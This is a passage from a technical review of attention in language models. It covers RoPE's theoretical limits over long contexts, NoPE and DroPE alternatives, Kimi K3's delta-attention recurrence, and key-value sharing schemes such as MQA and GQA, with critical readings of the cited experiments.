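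The limit is also very far away. For Qwen3-8B, with 64 pairs and a base of 1,000,000, R is about 1.65. Unless ζ exceeds about 1.34, the lower bound on reversals stays at zero until all 64 pairs count as fast, which takes more than 100 million tokens. A head that used only its fastest pair would respond by at most 0.96, so a requirement above 1.34 is extreme. The proof counts a pair as fast only after many turns. For measurements on real models, Wu and colleagues use a looser cutoff of about one turn, chosen by observation. With that cutoff, all 64 pairs count as fast after about 5 million tokens, but the proof no longer applies. Wu and colleagues call the bound deliberately conservative, and it doesn't explain failures at 16,000 tokens.

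### Earlier bounds and what they assume

Barbero and colleagues had already proved that a single rotating pair can't match content reliably over an unlimited distance. If a query and key start out aligned, the pair's contribution to the attention score falls to zero after a quarter turn and then becomes negative. For the slowest pair in the Llama-style example, a quarter turn takes about 650,000 tokens. A pair that starts further from alignment can lose its match sooner. The theorem doesn't cover what happens when other pairs compensate.

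*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* includes all the pairs but works with averages. Like *CoPE*, it assumes independent, equally spread coordinates, and it treats a relevant key as the query plus random noise. The relevant key's expected advantage over a random one is again proportional to Σ cos(m·ω_n). The paper calculates how large the base must be to keep this advantage from turning negative within the desired context. In the two-pair head, the advantage first turns negative at 22 tokens. A large enough base keeps relevant keys ahead on average, but a random key can still score higher in individual comparisons. Trained queries and keys are also far from independent, as the tight clusters in Llama 3 showed.

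*Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) adds an upper bound on the base, because floating-point arithmetic eventually can't represent the tiny rotations that a very large base produces. Its lower bounds keep distant positions from becoming confusable and the slow pairs from drifting too far. The paper concludes that there is a hard limit beyond one million tokens, whatever the architecture or training. That seems too strong, because Llama 2 with LongRoPE could still find a passkey at about 2.1 million tokens.

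Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) report the most pessimistic result, in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*. They fix the query and keys and draw distances at random, as Wu and colleagues later did. As the context grows, the chance that a far position outscores a nearer one approaches 0.5, and so does the chance that two keys swap order. They also prove that a score can stay the same when a key moves or when another token replaces it. Raising the base makes tokens easier to distinguish but positions harder.

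The Gaussian estimate assumes that no pair dominates the score and that the pairs are almost independent. Real heads can badly violate the first assumption. In the first layer of Qwen3-8B, one slow pair accounts for 92% of the total squared size of 40,960 score comparisons, and it turns by only 0.54 radians over 32,768 tokens. Wu and colleagues drop the assumption when they calculate the mean and variance, but they still need the Gaussian shape to estimate reversals. They concede that a sum over a fixed number of pairs has a maximum, so it can't become exactly Gaussian however long the text gets.

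In *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) ask which tasks a finite-precision transformer can perform at all, and they make no assumption about the distribution of queries and keys. Suppose a head has to select the token at distance k using one pair with speed ω, which gives a token at distance m a score of C·cos(ω·(m − k)). Finite-precision softmax gives the target a weight of exactly one if its score leads all the others by a fixed margin. At 1 radian per token, a token 44 positions from the target is rotated almost exactly seven full turns relative to it, so the lead shrinks to 0.00016·C. In half precision the margin is about 17, so C would have to be about 110,000, which exceeds the format's maximum of 65,504. More pairs or higher precision would extend the range, and a useful head doesn't need a weight of exactly one.

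Jerad and colleagues also trained small transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. They rotated every pair and tried seven bases. The table gives the length up to which a model made no errors, averaged over training runs.

| Task | No position encoding | RoPE, range over seven bases |
|---|---|---|
| Does the string start with "a"? | 470.5 | 146.9 to 402.9 |
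| Does the string contain "ab"? | 92.9 | 46.1 to 61.9 |

RoPE did better at six of the seven bases when the task was to check whether the string ended with "a", which requires only the nearest symbol. The usual base of 10,000 was the worst of the seven both for this task and for checking the first symbol. These results come from whole models rather than single heads, so they suggest that the disadvantage of rotation can persist after training, at least on toy tasks. The other theorems don't replace the finite-precision analysis, and that analysis doesn't estimate how often a preference reverses.

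### Diagnosing the failures in trained models

Wu and colleagues built RoPE Profiler to measure both weaknesses in running models. During an ordinary benchmark, it records up to four query tokens from each question and 16 key tokens from the context. It then calculates how their scores would change at every distance up to the input length, without running the model again. The Semantic Score is one minus the average estimated reversal rate, and the Positional Score is the average of g.

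The tests covered Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 49 settings, drawn from 23 tasks in nine benchmarks. A setting is a task at a particular length or difficulty. Eighteen of the 49 come from the BABILong benchmark. Twelve settings have 100 examples each, one has 150, three have only 12 and the other 33 have 25. The profiler used the 5% of heads whose fast share varied most across the settings.

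Each setting then got two ranks, r_S for its Semantic Score and r_P for its Positional Score, with 1 as the best. The tool combines them as

w = 1/2 + (r_S − r_P) / 96.

A setting with a high w is more prone to reversal than to insensitivity, compared with the other 48 settings. Reasoning tasks mostly had high values, and retrieval with several keys had low ones. The two models' rankings correlated at 0.658.

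The pattern is weaker evidence than it sounds. The ranks are relative, so some settings would look prone to reversal even if reversals caused no errors. The sampled tokens also may not matter for the answer. Length affects the diagnosis too. In Qwen, w for finding a person's location rises from 35% at a nominal 8,000 tokens to 62% at 16,000, which moves the task from one group to the other. But w also varies between tasks at the same nominal length. At a nominal 8,000 tokens, it is 17% for easy multi-key retrieval and 63% for questions about who gave what to whom.

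Retrieving the item next to a target in a list is the hardest case for the diagnosis. The task clearly needs positional resolution, yet in Qwen its three settings were the most prone to reversal of all 49. In Llama they ranked between 34th and 38th.

### Changing the fast pairs without training

Wu and colleagues chose the remedy for each setting based on the diagnosis. For the half of the settings most prone to reversal, they weakened the fast pairs in the selected heads, removed those pairs or stopped their rotation. For the other half, they strengthened the fast pairs by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5. If nothing helped, they tried again with 10% of the heads and a finer range of strengths. The table shows the best result for several settings, including the largest gain in each model.

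| Model and task | Examples | Change to fast pairs | Accuracy before | Best accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, counting objects, 16,000 tokens | 25 | Removed | 4% | 24% |
| Qwen, retrieving conversation topics | 150 | Strengthened | 58% | 66% |
| Qwen, adjacent list items, 3,000 tokens | 12 | Rotation stopped | 50% | 42% |
| Llama, adjacent list items, 3,000 tokens | 12 | Strengthened | 0% | 25% |
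| Llama, retrieving conversation topics | 150 | Strengthened | 74% | 80% |
| Llama, easy multi-key retrieval | 100 | Strengthened | 83% | 80% |

The headline gain of 20 percentage points is five more correct answers out of 25, and the gain of 25 points is three more out of 12. Accuracy improved in 31 of the 49 settings for Qwen and 32 for Llama. Across all 49, the median best gain was about 3 points for Qwen and 4 for Llama. In a setting with 25 examples, one more correct answer is a gain of 4 points.

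Wu and colleagues picked the best of three to seven attempts using the same examples on which they reported the gain, and they did not check the chosen settings on new examples. Picking the best of several noisy results would produce some gains even if the changes had no effect. They also tested only the remedy based on their diagnosis, so the experiment can't show whether the opposite remedy would have done worse. The gains on conversation topics are more convincing because they come from 150 examples and appear in both models.

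A few heads can strongly affect Llama's retrieval accuracy. Multiplying the fast part of the score by 1.5 in 5% of heads left accuracy on easy multi-key retrieval at 80%, but multiplying it by 2 reduced accuracy to 5%, and by 2.5 to zero. For Qwen on the adjacent-item task, the recommended remedy lowered accuracy or left it unchanged at all three lengths. This is consistent with the theory that weakening fast pairs can do harm, but it is evidence against the diagnosis behind the remedy.

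### Sharing the work among heads and layers

A theorem about one head doesn't rule out dividing the work among a model's hundreds of heads, so that no single head has to both separate neighboring positions and match content at long range. The induction circuit already does this. Its previous-token head separates neighboring positions, which lets the induction head match content at any distance. In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found that the fast-rotating pairs matter mainly in a few positional heads.

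Matching by content fails when the same content occurs more than once. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) found this in a multi-layer RoPE model trained to copy strings. The model's early heads derived positions from the markers around the text, but this method failed at new lengths. Its last layer also matched local context, and when similar substrings recurred, attention periodically went to the wrong tokens near the right one. Having several layers let the model combine the two methods, but on long, repetitive strings neither method corrected the other's errors.

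A head that specializes in distant content may also waste part of its capacity. In *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, Chiang and Yogatama showed in a controlled experiment that RoPE can leave some dimensions with little use. They suspect that these dimensions rotate through too wide a range of angles to help with long-distance retrieval. Du and colleagues conclude from their experiments that multiple heads and layers are not enough to overcome RoPE's limits. But current models do retrieve information across more than 100,000 tokens, so the limits can't be absolute at those lengths. It is still unclear how much of a model's remaining error comes from these limits.

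The division can also happen inside a head. If some pairs of dimensions don't rotate, they add an amount to each key's score that doesn't change with distance. This amount differs between "France" and "chair", so it can preserve the head's preference between them at every distance. It is the same for a single key at two positions, so the rotating pairs have to provide the information about position.

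*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* uses this in a design called RoPE-ID, which rotates a fraction of each head's coordinate pairs quickly and leaves the rest unrotated. The fast pairs still add noise, but they pass through all their angles within the training length, so a longer text should not make reversals much more common. On LongBench and RULER, models with 1 and 3 billion parameters handled longer texts better with RoPE-ID than with earlier methods that need no tuning.

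## Transformers with little or no position encoding

RoPE-ID leaves part of each head unrotated. Some designs remove position encoding from whole layers, and a few remove it from the whole model. This is usually called NoPE (no position encoding). A NoPE head computes its scores from q_i · k_j alone, so a longer text can't produce an unfamiliar angle and nothing needs rescaling. But the model has to get word order from somewhere else.

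### Position from the causal mask

The causal mask is one source of position information. Counting from 1, the token at position i can attend to i tokens, including itself. Suppose a head scores them all equally, so each gets a weight of 1/i. If the text begins with a start marker whose value is 1, and every other token has a value of 0, the head's output is 1/2 at position 2 and 1/10 at position 10. This output identifies the position, and later layers can read it from the residual stream.

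A later head can use it to attend to the previous token. If the MLPs in between convert 1/i into i and i², the head can compute the score

−C·(j − (i − 1))² = C·(2(i − 1)·j − j² − (i − 1)²).

Each of the first two terms on the right is a number from the query times a number from the key, so a dot product can compute their sum. The last term is the same for every key, so it doesn't affect the softmax output. With C = 10, the previous token's score is 10 higher than the scores of the tokens on either side of it.

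Haviv and colleagues found in 2022 that language models learn positional information without an encoding. Kazemnejad and colleagues went further in 2023, proving that the first attention layer of a NoPE transformer can recover positions exactly and that later layers can then imitate either absolute or relative encodings (cited in Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, 2025).

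This is compatible with the proof by Barbero and colleagues that a single NoPE head can't always pick out the previous token. Their counterexample is a start marker followed by the same token twice. It requires the two copies to have identical vectors, as they do in the first layer. By the second layer, the uniform head described above has added 1/2 to the stream at one copy and 1/3 at the other, so a head there can distinguish them.

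The start marker matters in this example. Gelberg and colleagues prove that if all the tokens in a text are identical, every head in a NoPE model attends uniformly and the model's output is the same at every position. The mask changes how many vectors a head averages, but averaging identical vectors always gives the same vector.

The signal also weakens at later positions. The value of 1/i changes by about 0.009 between positions 10 and 11, but by about a millionth between positions 1,000 and 1,001. In bfloat16, a number format common in language models, the last two values round to the same number.

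### Tracing the signal in trained models

Models with RoPE also pick up absolute position from the mask. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, show why. Even if a head's score is a function f(m) of distance alone, its attention weight is

a_ij = exp(f(i − j)) / Z_i,

where Z_i adds up exp(f(m)) over every distance back to the start of the text. This softmax denominator gains a term with each new token, so the weight depends on i as well as on distance. If f falls quickly enough, the sum levels off and the dependence disappears later in the text.

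They tested three models on 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens. For each head, they fitted a separate value for every distance and measured how much the fit improved when they added the absolute positions of the query and key. They then removed the causal mask without retraining, so that every denominator had the same number of terms. At the first five positions, where the improvement was largest, removing the mask eliminated 80% of it in Qwen 2.5 3B, 62% in Llama 3.2 3B and 49% in Mistral 7B. The improvement was about a quarter as large by positions 5 to 11, and small after the first 25 tokens.

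Ruscio and colleagues attribute the remaining signal to the residual stream, and trace part of it to the first token. Under a causal mask, this token can attend only to itself, so its vector in every layer depends only on its own embedding. Heads that use the token as an attention sink pass that fixed vector on. Replacing the embedding of Llama's start marker removed 40% of the remaining signal at early positions.

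These percentages are approximate. Removing the causal mask lets tokens see later text, which changes far more than the number of terms in the softmax denominator. The test on the start marker also ran without the mask, so the first token could see the whole passage. The paper's formula applies the fit to attention scores, which a head's own denominator can't affect, but the results for Mistral's first layer make sense only if the fit was applied to attention weights. All three models were trained with RoPE, so the measurements show where a position signal can arise but not how a NoPE model uses one.

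### Training with RoPE and then removing it

In practice, NoPE models learn less well, as the partial-rotation experiments showed. Gelberg and colleagues, at Sakana AI and the University of Oxford, propose a compromise called DroPE, in which a model trains with RoPE until near the end, then trains briefly without it to adjust. This last stage, which they call recalibration, uses texts of the original length.

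They tried this on a model with about half a billion parameters, which they trained for 16,000 steps on 16 billion tokens of web text in 1,024-token sequences.

| RoPE removed after | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 steps (NoPE throughout) | 23.77 |
| 8,000 steps | 22.42 |
| 14,000 steps | 21.73 |
| Never | 21.72 |

Within the last 2,000 training steps, the model without RoPE caught up with the one that kept it. So RoPE seems to help more during training than it does when the finished model makes predictions.

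Gelberg and colleagues attribute this to the start of training, when the model's token embeddings are small random vectors that differ little from one another. NoPE attention is then almost uniform. Averaging can't drive the vectors further apart, and the gradients that would train a head to prefer certain positions stay small. The paper proves an upper limit on these gradients, but the limit grows exponentially with the number of layers, so it is too loose to be informative for deep models. More convincingly, the researchers measured the gradients toward current-token and previous-token attention before training and found them much larger with RoPE than with NoPE, with a wider gap in deeper layers.

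They also argue that RoPE makes it harder to extend a model to longer texts. Rescaling has to slow the slowest pairs even further. Heads that match content rely on these pairs, so their scores shift, especially for distant tokens. In a test at up to twice the training length, a model with YaRN kept its perplexity low but failed to retrieve information from far back, much like a model that cuts off the start of the text.

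This failure is not inevitable without fine-tuning on long texts, though Gelberg and colleagues say it is. In tests by Tian and colleagues, Llama 3 8B with YaRN and no fine-tuning scored 79.9 on RULER at 16 times its original context length.

### How well DroPE extends the context

The next table shows how often, in percent, versions of the half-billion-parameter model retrieved planted numbers from 2,048-token texts. No version had trained on texts that long.

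| Version | Numbers for several keys | Number for one key among several | All numbers for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with NTK-aware scaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| NoPE throughout | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

DroPE did best on all three tasks. The model that never had RoPE also beat YaRN on two of them, despite its worse perplexity. This result supports the claim that RoPE's rotations hinder context extension.

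Gelberg and colleagues then applied DroPE to finished models. SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model, had been trained on 600 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048 tokens. They removed its RoPE and recalibrated the model on 30, 60 or 120 billion tokens. It recovered 95% of its performance on short-context tasks within the first 5 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number used in its original training. The table gives its accuracy at finding one planted number and its average score across all of LongBench, a set of long-context tasks.

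| Version of SmolLM | 2 times original length | 4 times | 8 times | LongBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK-aware scaling | 29.84 | 14.37 | 7.19 | 12.21 |
| YaRN | 48.25 | 25.62 | 12.18 | 13.07 |
| LongRoPE2 | 44.20 | 26.20 | 16.45 | not given |
| DroPE | 74.92 | 55.00 | 52.20 | 13.81 |

DroPE's advantage in retrieval is large, but it leads YaRN by less than one point over the whole of LongBench. The paper's main text reports four LongBench tasks on which the difference is bigger. On three long-text tasks, Llama 2 7B averaged 26.1 with DroPE after recalibration on 20 billion tokens, 21.9 with NTK-aware scaling, 20.0 with no extension and 19.1 with YaRN, so YaRN was a weak baseline here.

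DroPE also had an advantage in the SmolLM comparison, because the model got billions of tokens of extra training when RoPE was removed, while the rescaled versions got none. The half-billion-parameter comparison is fairer in this respect, because every version was trained on the same number of tokens. DroPE does use some long texts. Like YaRN, it sharpens softmax as the context grows, and Gelberg and colleagues chose the strength by minimizing perplexity on texts of the target length. For SmolLM, the scores are multiplied by 1 + 0.103·ln(s), or 1.21 at eight times the original length.

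Average scores on short tasks barely changed, going from 53.1 to 53.4 for the small SmolLM and from 60.25 to 60.62 for a version with 1.7 billion parameters. But these tasks are mostly multiple-choice questions with short prompts. Removing RoPE may weaken abilities they don't test, such as passkey retrieval, where Africa found a drop in the DroPE version of Llama-2-7B.

### RoPE in local layers, NoPE in global ones

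Another compromise uses RoPE only in local layers. These layers use sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to the last w tokens. Global layers attend to the whole text and have no position encoding. With a window of 128, RoPE is never applied to distances above 127, however long the text becomes.

The global layers still seem to receive information about distance. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, explain this by the overlap between the local layers' windows, which gives nearby tokens similar vectors. Suppose a local layer averages the vectors of the last w tokens, and these vectors are unrelated and of similar length. Two outputs d positions apart then share w − d of their w terms, so their cosine similarity is about 1 − d/w.

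A similar pattern appears when a global layer averages everything before each position, but it fades at later positions. The similarity between the outputs at positions i and i − d is about √(1 − d/i), which approaches 1 for a fixed d as i grows.

| What the layer averages | Position | Similarity, 10 tokens apart | Similarity, 50 tokens apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 64 tokens | any after the first window | 0.84 | 0.22 |
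| All earlier tokens | 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.975 |
| All earlier tokens | 100,000 | 0.99995 | 0.99975 |

For a global head to use this, its query and key matrices have to turn similar vectors into high scores. Dawes and colleagues write the average score at distance d as

ℓ(d) = Σ_ab M_ab · G_ab(d), with M = W_Q^T W_K / √(head size),

where G(d) is the average product of the coordinates of two stream vectors d tokens apart. In a new model M is random and ℓ(d) is flat on average. If the mechanism is right, a preference for recent tokens should appear in the stream before training and in the global scores only as training proceeds.

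In models with 120 and 350 million parameters that alternate local layers with RoPE and global layers without it, smaller windows generally gave a stronger preference for recent tokens in the stream and a lower loss, even though they use less computation. When the local layers also had no RoPE, models with large windows failed to learn language properly.

Nearby words in real text are related, which could produce the same pattern, so Dawes and colleagues repeated the measurements on random tokens. The preference for recent tokens remained, though it appeared less consistently in the global scores. They did not remove the preference from a running model, and they acknowledge that they can't isolate its causal role. A preference that falls smoothly with distance gives a head only a rough indication of how recent a token is, which is much less information than RoPE provides to a previous-token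 head.

The approach has spread anyway. According to Dawes and colleagues, the global layers of mixed models have moved from full RoPE, as in Gemma 2, to partial rotation, as in Qwen3-Next, and most recently to NoPE. This doesn't always improve results. In the half-billion-parameter comparison by Gelberg and colleagues, a model of this mixed type retrieved one key among several in 25.6% of attempts, compared with 36.2% for plain NoPE.

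### Kimi K3 and order from recurrence

Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has no RoPE in any layer. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, knows of no earlier frontier-level model built this way, and describes K3 as a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model from 2025. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. Of its 93 layers, 24 attend to the whole text using MLA, the compressed form of attention. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which keeps no separate keys and values for past tokens. According to *Kimi K3*, a guide from the developers of SGLang, software for running language models, a group of three KDA layers followed by one MLA layer repeats 23 times, with one more MLA layer at the end.

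KDA is a form of linear attention. The simplest form stores the past in one matrix, S = Σ_j k_j v_j^T, and reads it with the query as S^T q. This gives Σ_j (k_j · q) v_j, which is attention without softmax. As with a NoPE head, reordering the past keys and values together doesn't change the output, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

KDA makes order matter by changing its state S at each token instead of only adding to it. Each of the 96 heads in a layer has its own 128-by-128 state and does the following at token t.

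1. It multiplies each row of the old state by its own factor between 0 and 1, which lets old information fade. The 128 factors form a vector α_t, which the layer computes from the current token's stream.
2. It reads what the faded state holds for the current key k_t.
3. It subtracts this from the new value v_t and writes a fraction β_t of the difference back under the same key.
4. It reads the updated state with the query q_t to get its output.

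The first three steps together are

S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) Diag(α_t) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_t^T.

Suppose two tokens have the same key, of length 1, and the values 10 and 20. Let every α be 0.9 and every β be 0.5. Starting from an empty state, the head stores 5 after the first token. Multiplying by α reduces this to 4.5, and the second token brings it to 0.5 × 4.5 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.25. The result is 9.5 if the tokens come in the opposite order, so the state depends on which value came last.

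Applying the rule repeatedly shows what an earlier token at position j contributes to the output at position i. It is v_j multiplied by

w_ij = β_j · q_i^T P_i P_{i−1} ⋯ P_{j+1} k_j, where P_u = (I − β_u k_u k_u^T) Diag(α_u).

Each token in between adds one factor P, so a contribution generally shrinks with distance. A row with a constant α of 0.99 keeps 37% of its content after 100 tokens, and one with 0.999 keeps 37% after 1,000. A separate factor for every row seems to help. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes another model with KDA layers, reports that KDA lowered loss by about 0.02 in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, compared with Gated DeltaNet, a similar mechanism with one fading factor per head.

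SGLang attributes K3's ability to track token order to this recurrence. Its diagram of a KDA layer also shows convolutions, which provide local order by combining each token's vector with those of its neighbors. K3's global layers have no recurrence or convolutions, so they depend on the KDA layers to write order information into the residual stream. Dawes and colleagues extended their account to this case. If a layer's memory fades by a constant factor λ per token, the similarity between two of its outputs d tokens apart is about λ^d, whatever the length of the text. Their small models with KDA and global NoPE layers developed the same bias toward recent tokens as their models with sliding windows, but the researchers did not examine K3.

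Kimi K3's model card lists a context of 1,048,576 tokens, and the model has no rotations that needed rescaling to reach this length. On BrowseComp, a test of searching the web for hard-to-find facts, K3 scored 90.4 with the full context available and 91.2 when the software condensed the history at 300,000 tokens. These scores suggest that the long context is usable, but they don't show how well the model finds a given token in it. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) similarly objects that the evidence at this length consists of benchmark scores rather than measurements of the mechanism. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), mentions reinforcement learning with million-token contexts, so the model's success doesn't show that NoPE generalizes far beyond its training length.

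Moonshot's next version, K3.1 Pro, came out in November 2026. It keeps the 69 KDA layers, according to Raschka, but its other 24 layers attend to a selection of tokens instead of the whole text.

### Fixed QK matrices and hidden positions

A NoPE head is easier to interpret in one respect, because a single QK matrix describes it at every distance. But the matrix alone doesn't show how the head's scores depend on distance, because the position information is in the vectors it multiplies. In the formula from Dawes and colleagues, M comes from the weights, while all the dependence on distance is in G(d), which researchers can measure only by running the model on text. Bento's weight-based measure of how much a head's scores can change with distance would therefore be zero for every NoPE head, even those whose scores do change.

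Experiments are also harder with NoPE because a head has no separate positional part to alter. With RoPE, a researcher can change a head's rotations without changing its content, as Li did by deleting the sine terms. In a NoPE model, patching a vector from one position into another may carry over traces of its old position and neighbors along with its content, so a change in the output could come from any of the three.

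KDA layers have no softmax weights to inspect, but the numbers w_ij can serve a similar purpose. Unlike attention weights, they can be negative and needn't add up to one. They also depend on every token between j and i, since each contributes a factor P. A KDA head therefore has a matrix W_Q^T P_i ⋯ P_{j+1} W_K that changes with the intervening text, rather than a QK matrix that is fixed or changes only with distance. This expression leaves out the convolutions.

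## Sharing keys and values between heads

Most of Kimi K3's layers don't store a key and a value for every past token. Most other models do in at least some layers, and reading this KV cache limits how fast they can generate text. The most common remedy is to keep ordinary attention but share the same keys and values among several heads.

### The cost of reading the cache

To generate one token, the processor has to read the whole KV cache from memory. Each two-byte number in a key is used in only one multiplication and one addition, which is one operation per byte. Nvidia's H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025, *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding*), so most of its computing power goes unused during this step.

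Training is different because the whole text is available from the start, so the processor can compare each key it reads with many queries. In generation, the next query doesn't exist until the model has produced the current token. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, calculated that the memory traffic per operation then grows in proportion to

n/D + 1/b,

where n is the length of the text, D is the width of the residual stream and b is the number of texts the processor handles together. The term 1/b comes from the model's weights, which the processor reads once for the whole batch, so a larger batch reduces it. The term n/D comes from the KV cache, and a larger batch doesn't help there because every text has its own cache.

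### From MHA to MQA and GQA

In standard multi-head attention (MHA), each of the H heads in a layer has its own W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Shazeer proposed multi-query attention (MQA), in which each head keeps its own W_Q and W_O but all heads share one W_K and one W_V. Sharing them divides the n/D term by H.

Grouped-query attention (GQA), which Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) introduced in *GQA*, lies between the two. It divides the heads into G groups and gives each group one W_K and one W_V. With a single group it is the same as MQA, and with H groups it is the same as MHA. A head u in group g computes

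score: s^u_ij = q^u_i · k^g_j / √d

output at i: W_O^u Σ_j a^u_ij v^g_j

This example uses a large model with 61 layers, each with 128 heads of 128 dimensions, and a text of 131,072 tokens. Keys and values are stored at two bytes per number. The reading times assume the H100's memory speed of 3.35 terabytes per second.

| Design | Key and value sets per layer | Numbers per token and layer | Whole cache | Time to read it once | Operations per byte |
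|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHA | 128 | 32,768 | 524 GB | 156 ms | 1 |
| GQA, 8 groups | 8 | 2,048 | 33 GB | 9.8 ms | 16 |
| MQA | 1 | 256 | 4.1 GB | 1.2 ms | 128 |

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the MHA cache for this one text would fill more than six of them.

Sharing doesn't reduce the arithmetic. *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (2026) points out that every head still compares its own query with every key. At the H100's top speed, these calculations take about 0.5 milliseconds per token in all three designs. Sharing therefore speeds up generation much more than it speeds up reading a long prompt, where the arithmetic takes most of the time.

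MQA loses much of its advantage when several processors run one model. Each processor usually handles some of the heads, so with MQA each one needs a copy of the single set of keys and values. If the example model ran on eight processors, MQA would need 4.1 gigabytes of cache on each. GQA with eight groups would need the same amount, because each processor would hold the keys and values for a different group.

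### What sharing costs in quality

A simpler way to shrink the cache is to use fewer heads or smaller ones. Shazeer compared these options in an English-to-German translation model, widening the MLPs as needed so that every version had 211 million parameters. Lower log-perplexity is better, and so is a higher BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations.

| Design | Heads | Dimensions per head | Cached numbers per token and layer | Log-perplexity | BLEU |
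|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHA | 8 | 128 | 2,048 | 1.424 | 26.7 |
| MQA | 8 | 128 | 256 | 1.439 | 26.5 |
| MHA | 1 | 128 | 256 | 1.518 | 25.8 |
| MHA | 2 | 64 | 256 | 1.480 | 26.2 |
| MHA | 4 | 32 | 256 | 1.488 | 26.1 |
| MHA | 8 | 16 | 256 | 1.513 | 25.8 |

The last five versions have caches of the same size, and MQA is clearly the best of them. It also cut the time for one decoding step, on a batch of 1,024 texts, from 47 to 3.9 milliseconds. Having many different queries seems to matter more than many different keys and values. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) found the same in models with 1.2 billion parameters, where adding query heads lowered the loss more than adding the same number of key and value heads.

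### Converting trained models

In 2023 many good models used MHA, and retraining them from scratch would have been expensive. Ainslie and colleagues converted the T5 XXL model by averaging the W_K matrices and the W_V matrices separately within each group, then training the model for another 5% of its original number of steps. The table shows the time per sample and the average score on five summarization tasks, one translation task and one question-answering task.

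| Model | Time per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| T5 Large, MHA | 0.37 s | 46.0 |
| T5 XXL, MHA | 1.51 s | 47.2 |
| T5 XXL, converted to GQA with 8 groups | 0.28 s | 47.1 |
| T5 XXL, converted to MQA | 0.24 s | 46.6 |

Averaging the heads' key and value matrices worked better than keeping one head's matrices or starting from random ones. This is surprising because the numbers in a T5 head's keys have no fixed meaning. If two heads behaved identically but had opposite signs in their queries and keys, their average W_K would be zero. The GQA version performed reasonably well before the extra training, while the MQA version needed the training to be useful.

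MQA was also less stable. When Ainslie and colleagues trained T5 Large with MQA from scratch, the loss spiked often, and the models failed as soon as fine-tuning on long inputs began. They did not train a GQA model from scratch, so the table provides little evidence about GQA in models that have it from the start, as most now do. Later evidence on those models is mixed. Raschka reports that GQA did about as well as MHA in the Llama 2 paper's tests, but his guide to attention variants cites DeepSeek tests in which it did worse.

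### GQA in current open models

GQA remains common. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists it for many open models from 2026, including Domyn Edge (4 billion parameters), IBM's Granite 4.1 (30 billion), Marin's base model (535 billion) and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro (about a trillion). Many of these open models combine it with sliding-window layers.

The main alternative is MLA, which compresses keys and values instead of sharing them. Raschka considers GQA more robust, simpler to implement and easier to train, because in his experience it needs less tuning. Colleagues have told him that MLA works well only in larger models and that GQA seems better below about 100 billion parameters. In line with this, the Indian developer Sarvam used GQA in its 30-billion-parameter model and MLA in its 105-billion-parameter model. But Marin and MiMo-V2.5-Pro show that size alone doesn't determine the choice.

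GQA needs more memory than MLA. Granite 4.1 uses GQA with eight sets of keys and values in each of its 64 layers, and it caches 256 kibibytes per token. Tencent's Hy4 uses MLA and caches 93 kibibytes per token, even though it has 770 billion parameters.

### What heads in a group have in common

Leaving out rotary encoding, head u in group g of a GQA layer has the QK circuit (W_Q^u)^T W_K^g and the OV circuit W_O^u W_V^g. Heads in the same group can attend to different tokens because their queries differ. If two of them attend to the same token, they receive the same value vector, and any difference in what they write comes from W_O.

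Sharing also limits what a layer can read from earlier tokens. Granite 4.1's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and with MHA, its 32 heads of 128 dimensions each could together read all of them. With eight value projections, the heads can together read at most 1,024, and no head in that layer can read the rest. The same limit applies to keys.

Some measures can't tell the heads of a group apart. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) uses only the weights to measure how well one head's output lines up with what a later head's W_K reads. In a GQA model, all the heads in a group share the same W_K and therefore get the same score, so the measure could identify the group that contains an induction head but not the head itself.

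### Interventions on shared keys and values

Suppose the toy head from "dogs often bark", without rotation, shares its keys with a second head. The query for "bark" is (4, 0) in the first head, which attends to nouns, and (0, 4) in the second, which attends to verbs. To test the noun head, a researcher changes the cached key of "dogs" from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The noun head's attention to "dogs" falls from 89% to 33%, as intended, but the verb head's rises from 5% to 49%. Any change in the model's output could therefore come from either head.

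| What the researcher changes | Heads directly affected |
|---|---|
| One head's query | That head |
| One cached key | Every head in the group |
| One cached value | Every head in the group that attends to the token |
| One head's output, before W_O | That head |

*QK-Wanda* (2026), which describes a method for deleting unimportant weights, also notes that deleting a weight from W_Q changes one query head, while deleting one from W_K changes every query head that shares those keys. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads and eight sets of keys and values, so deleting a weight from W_K changes four heads.

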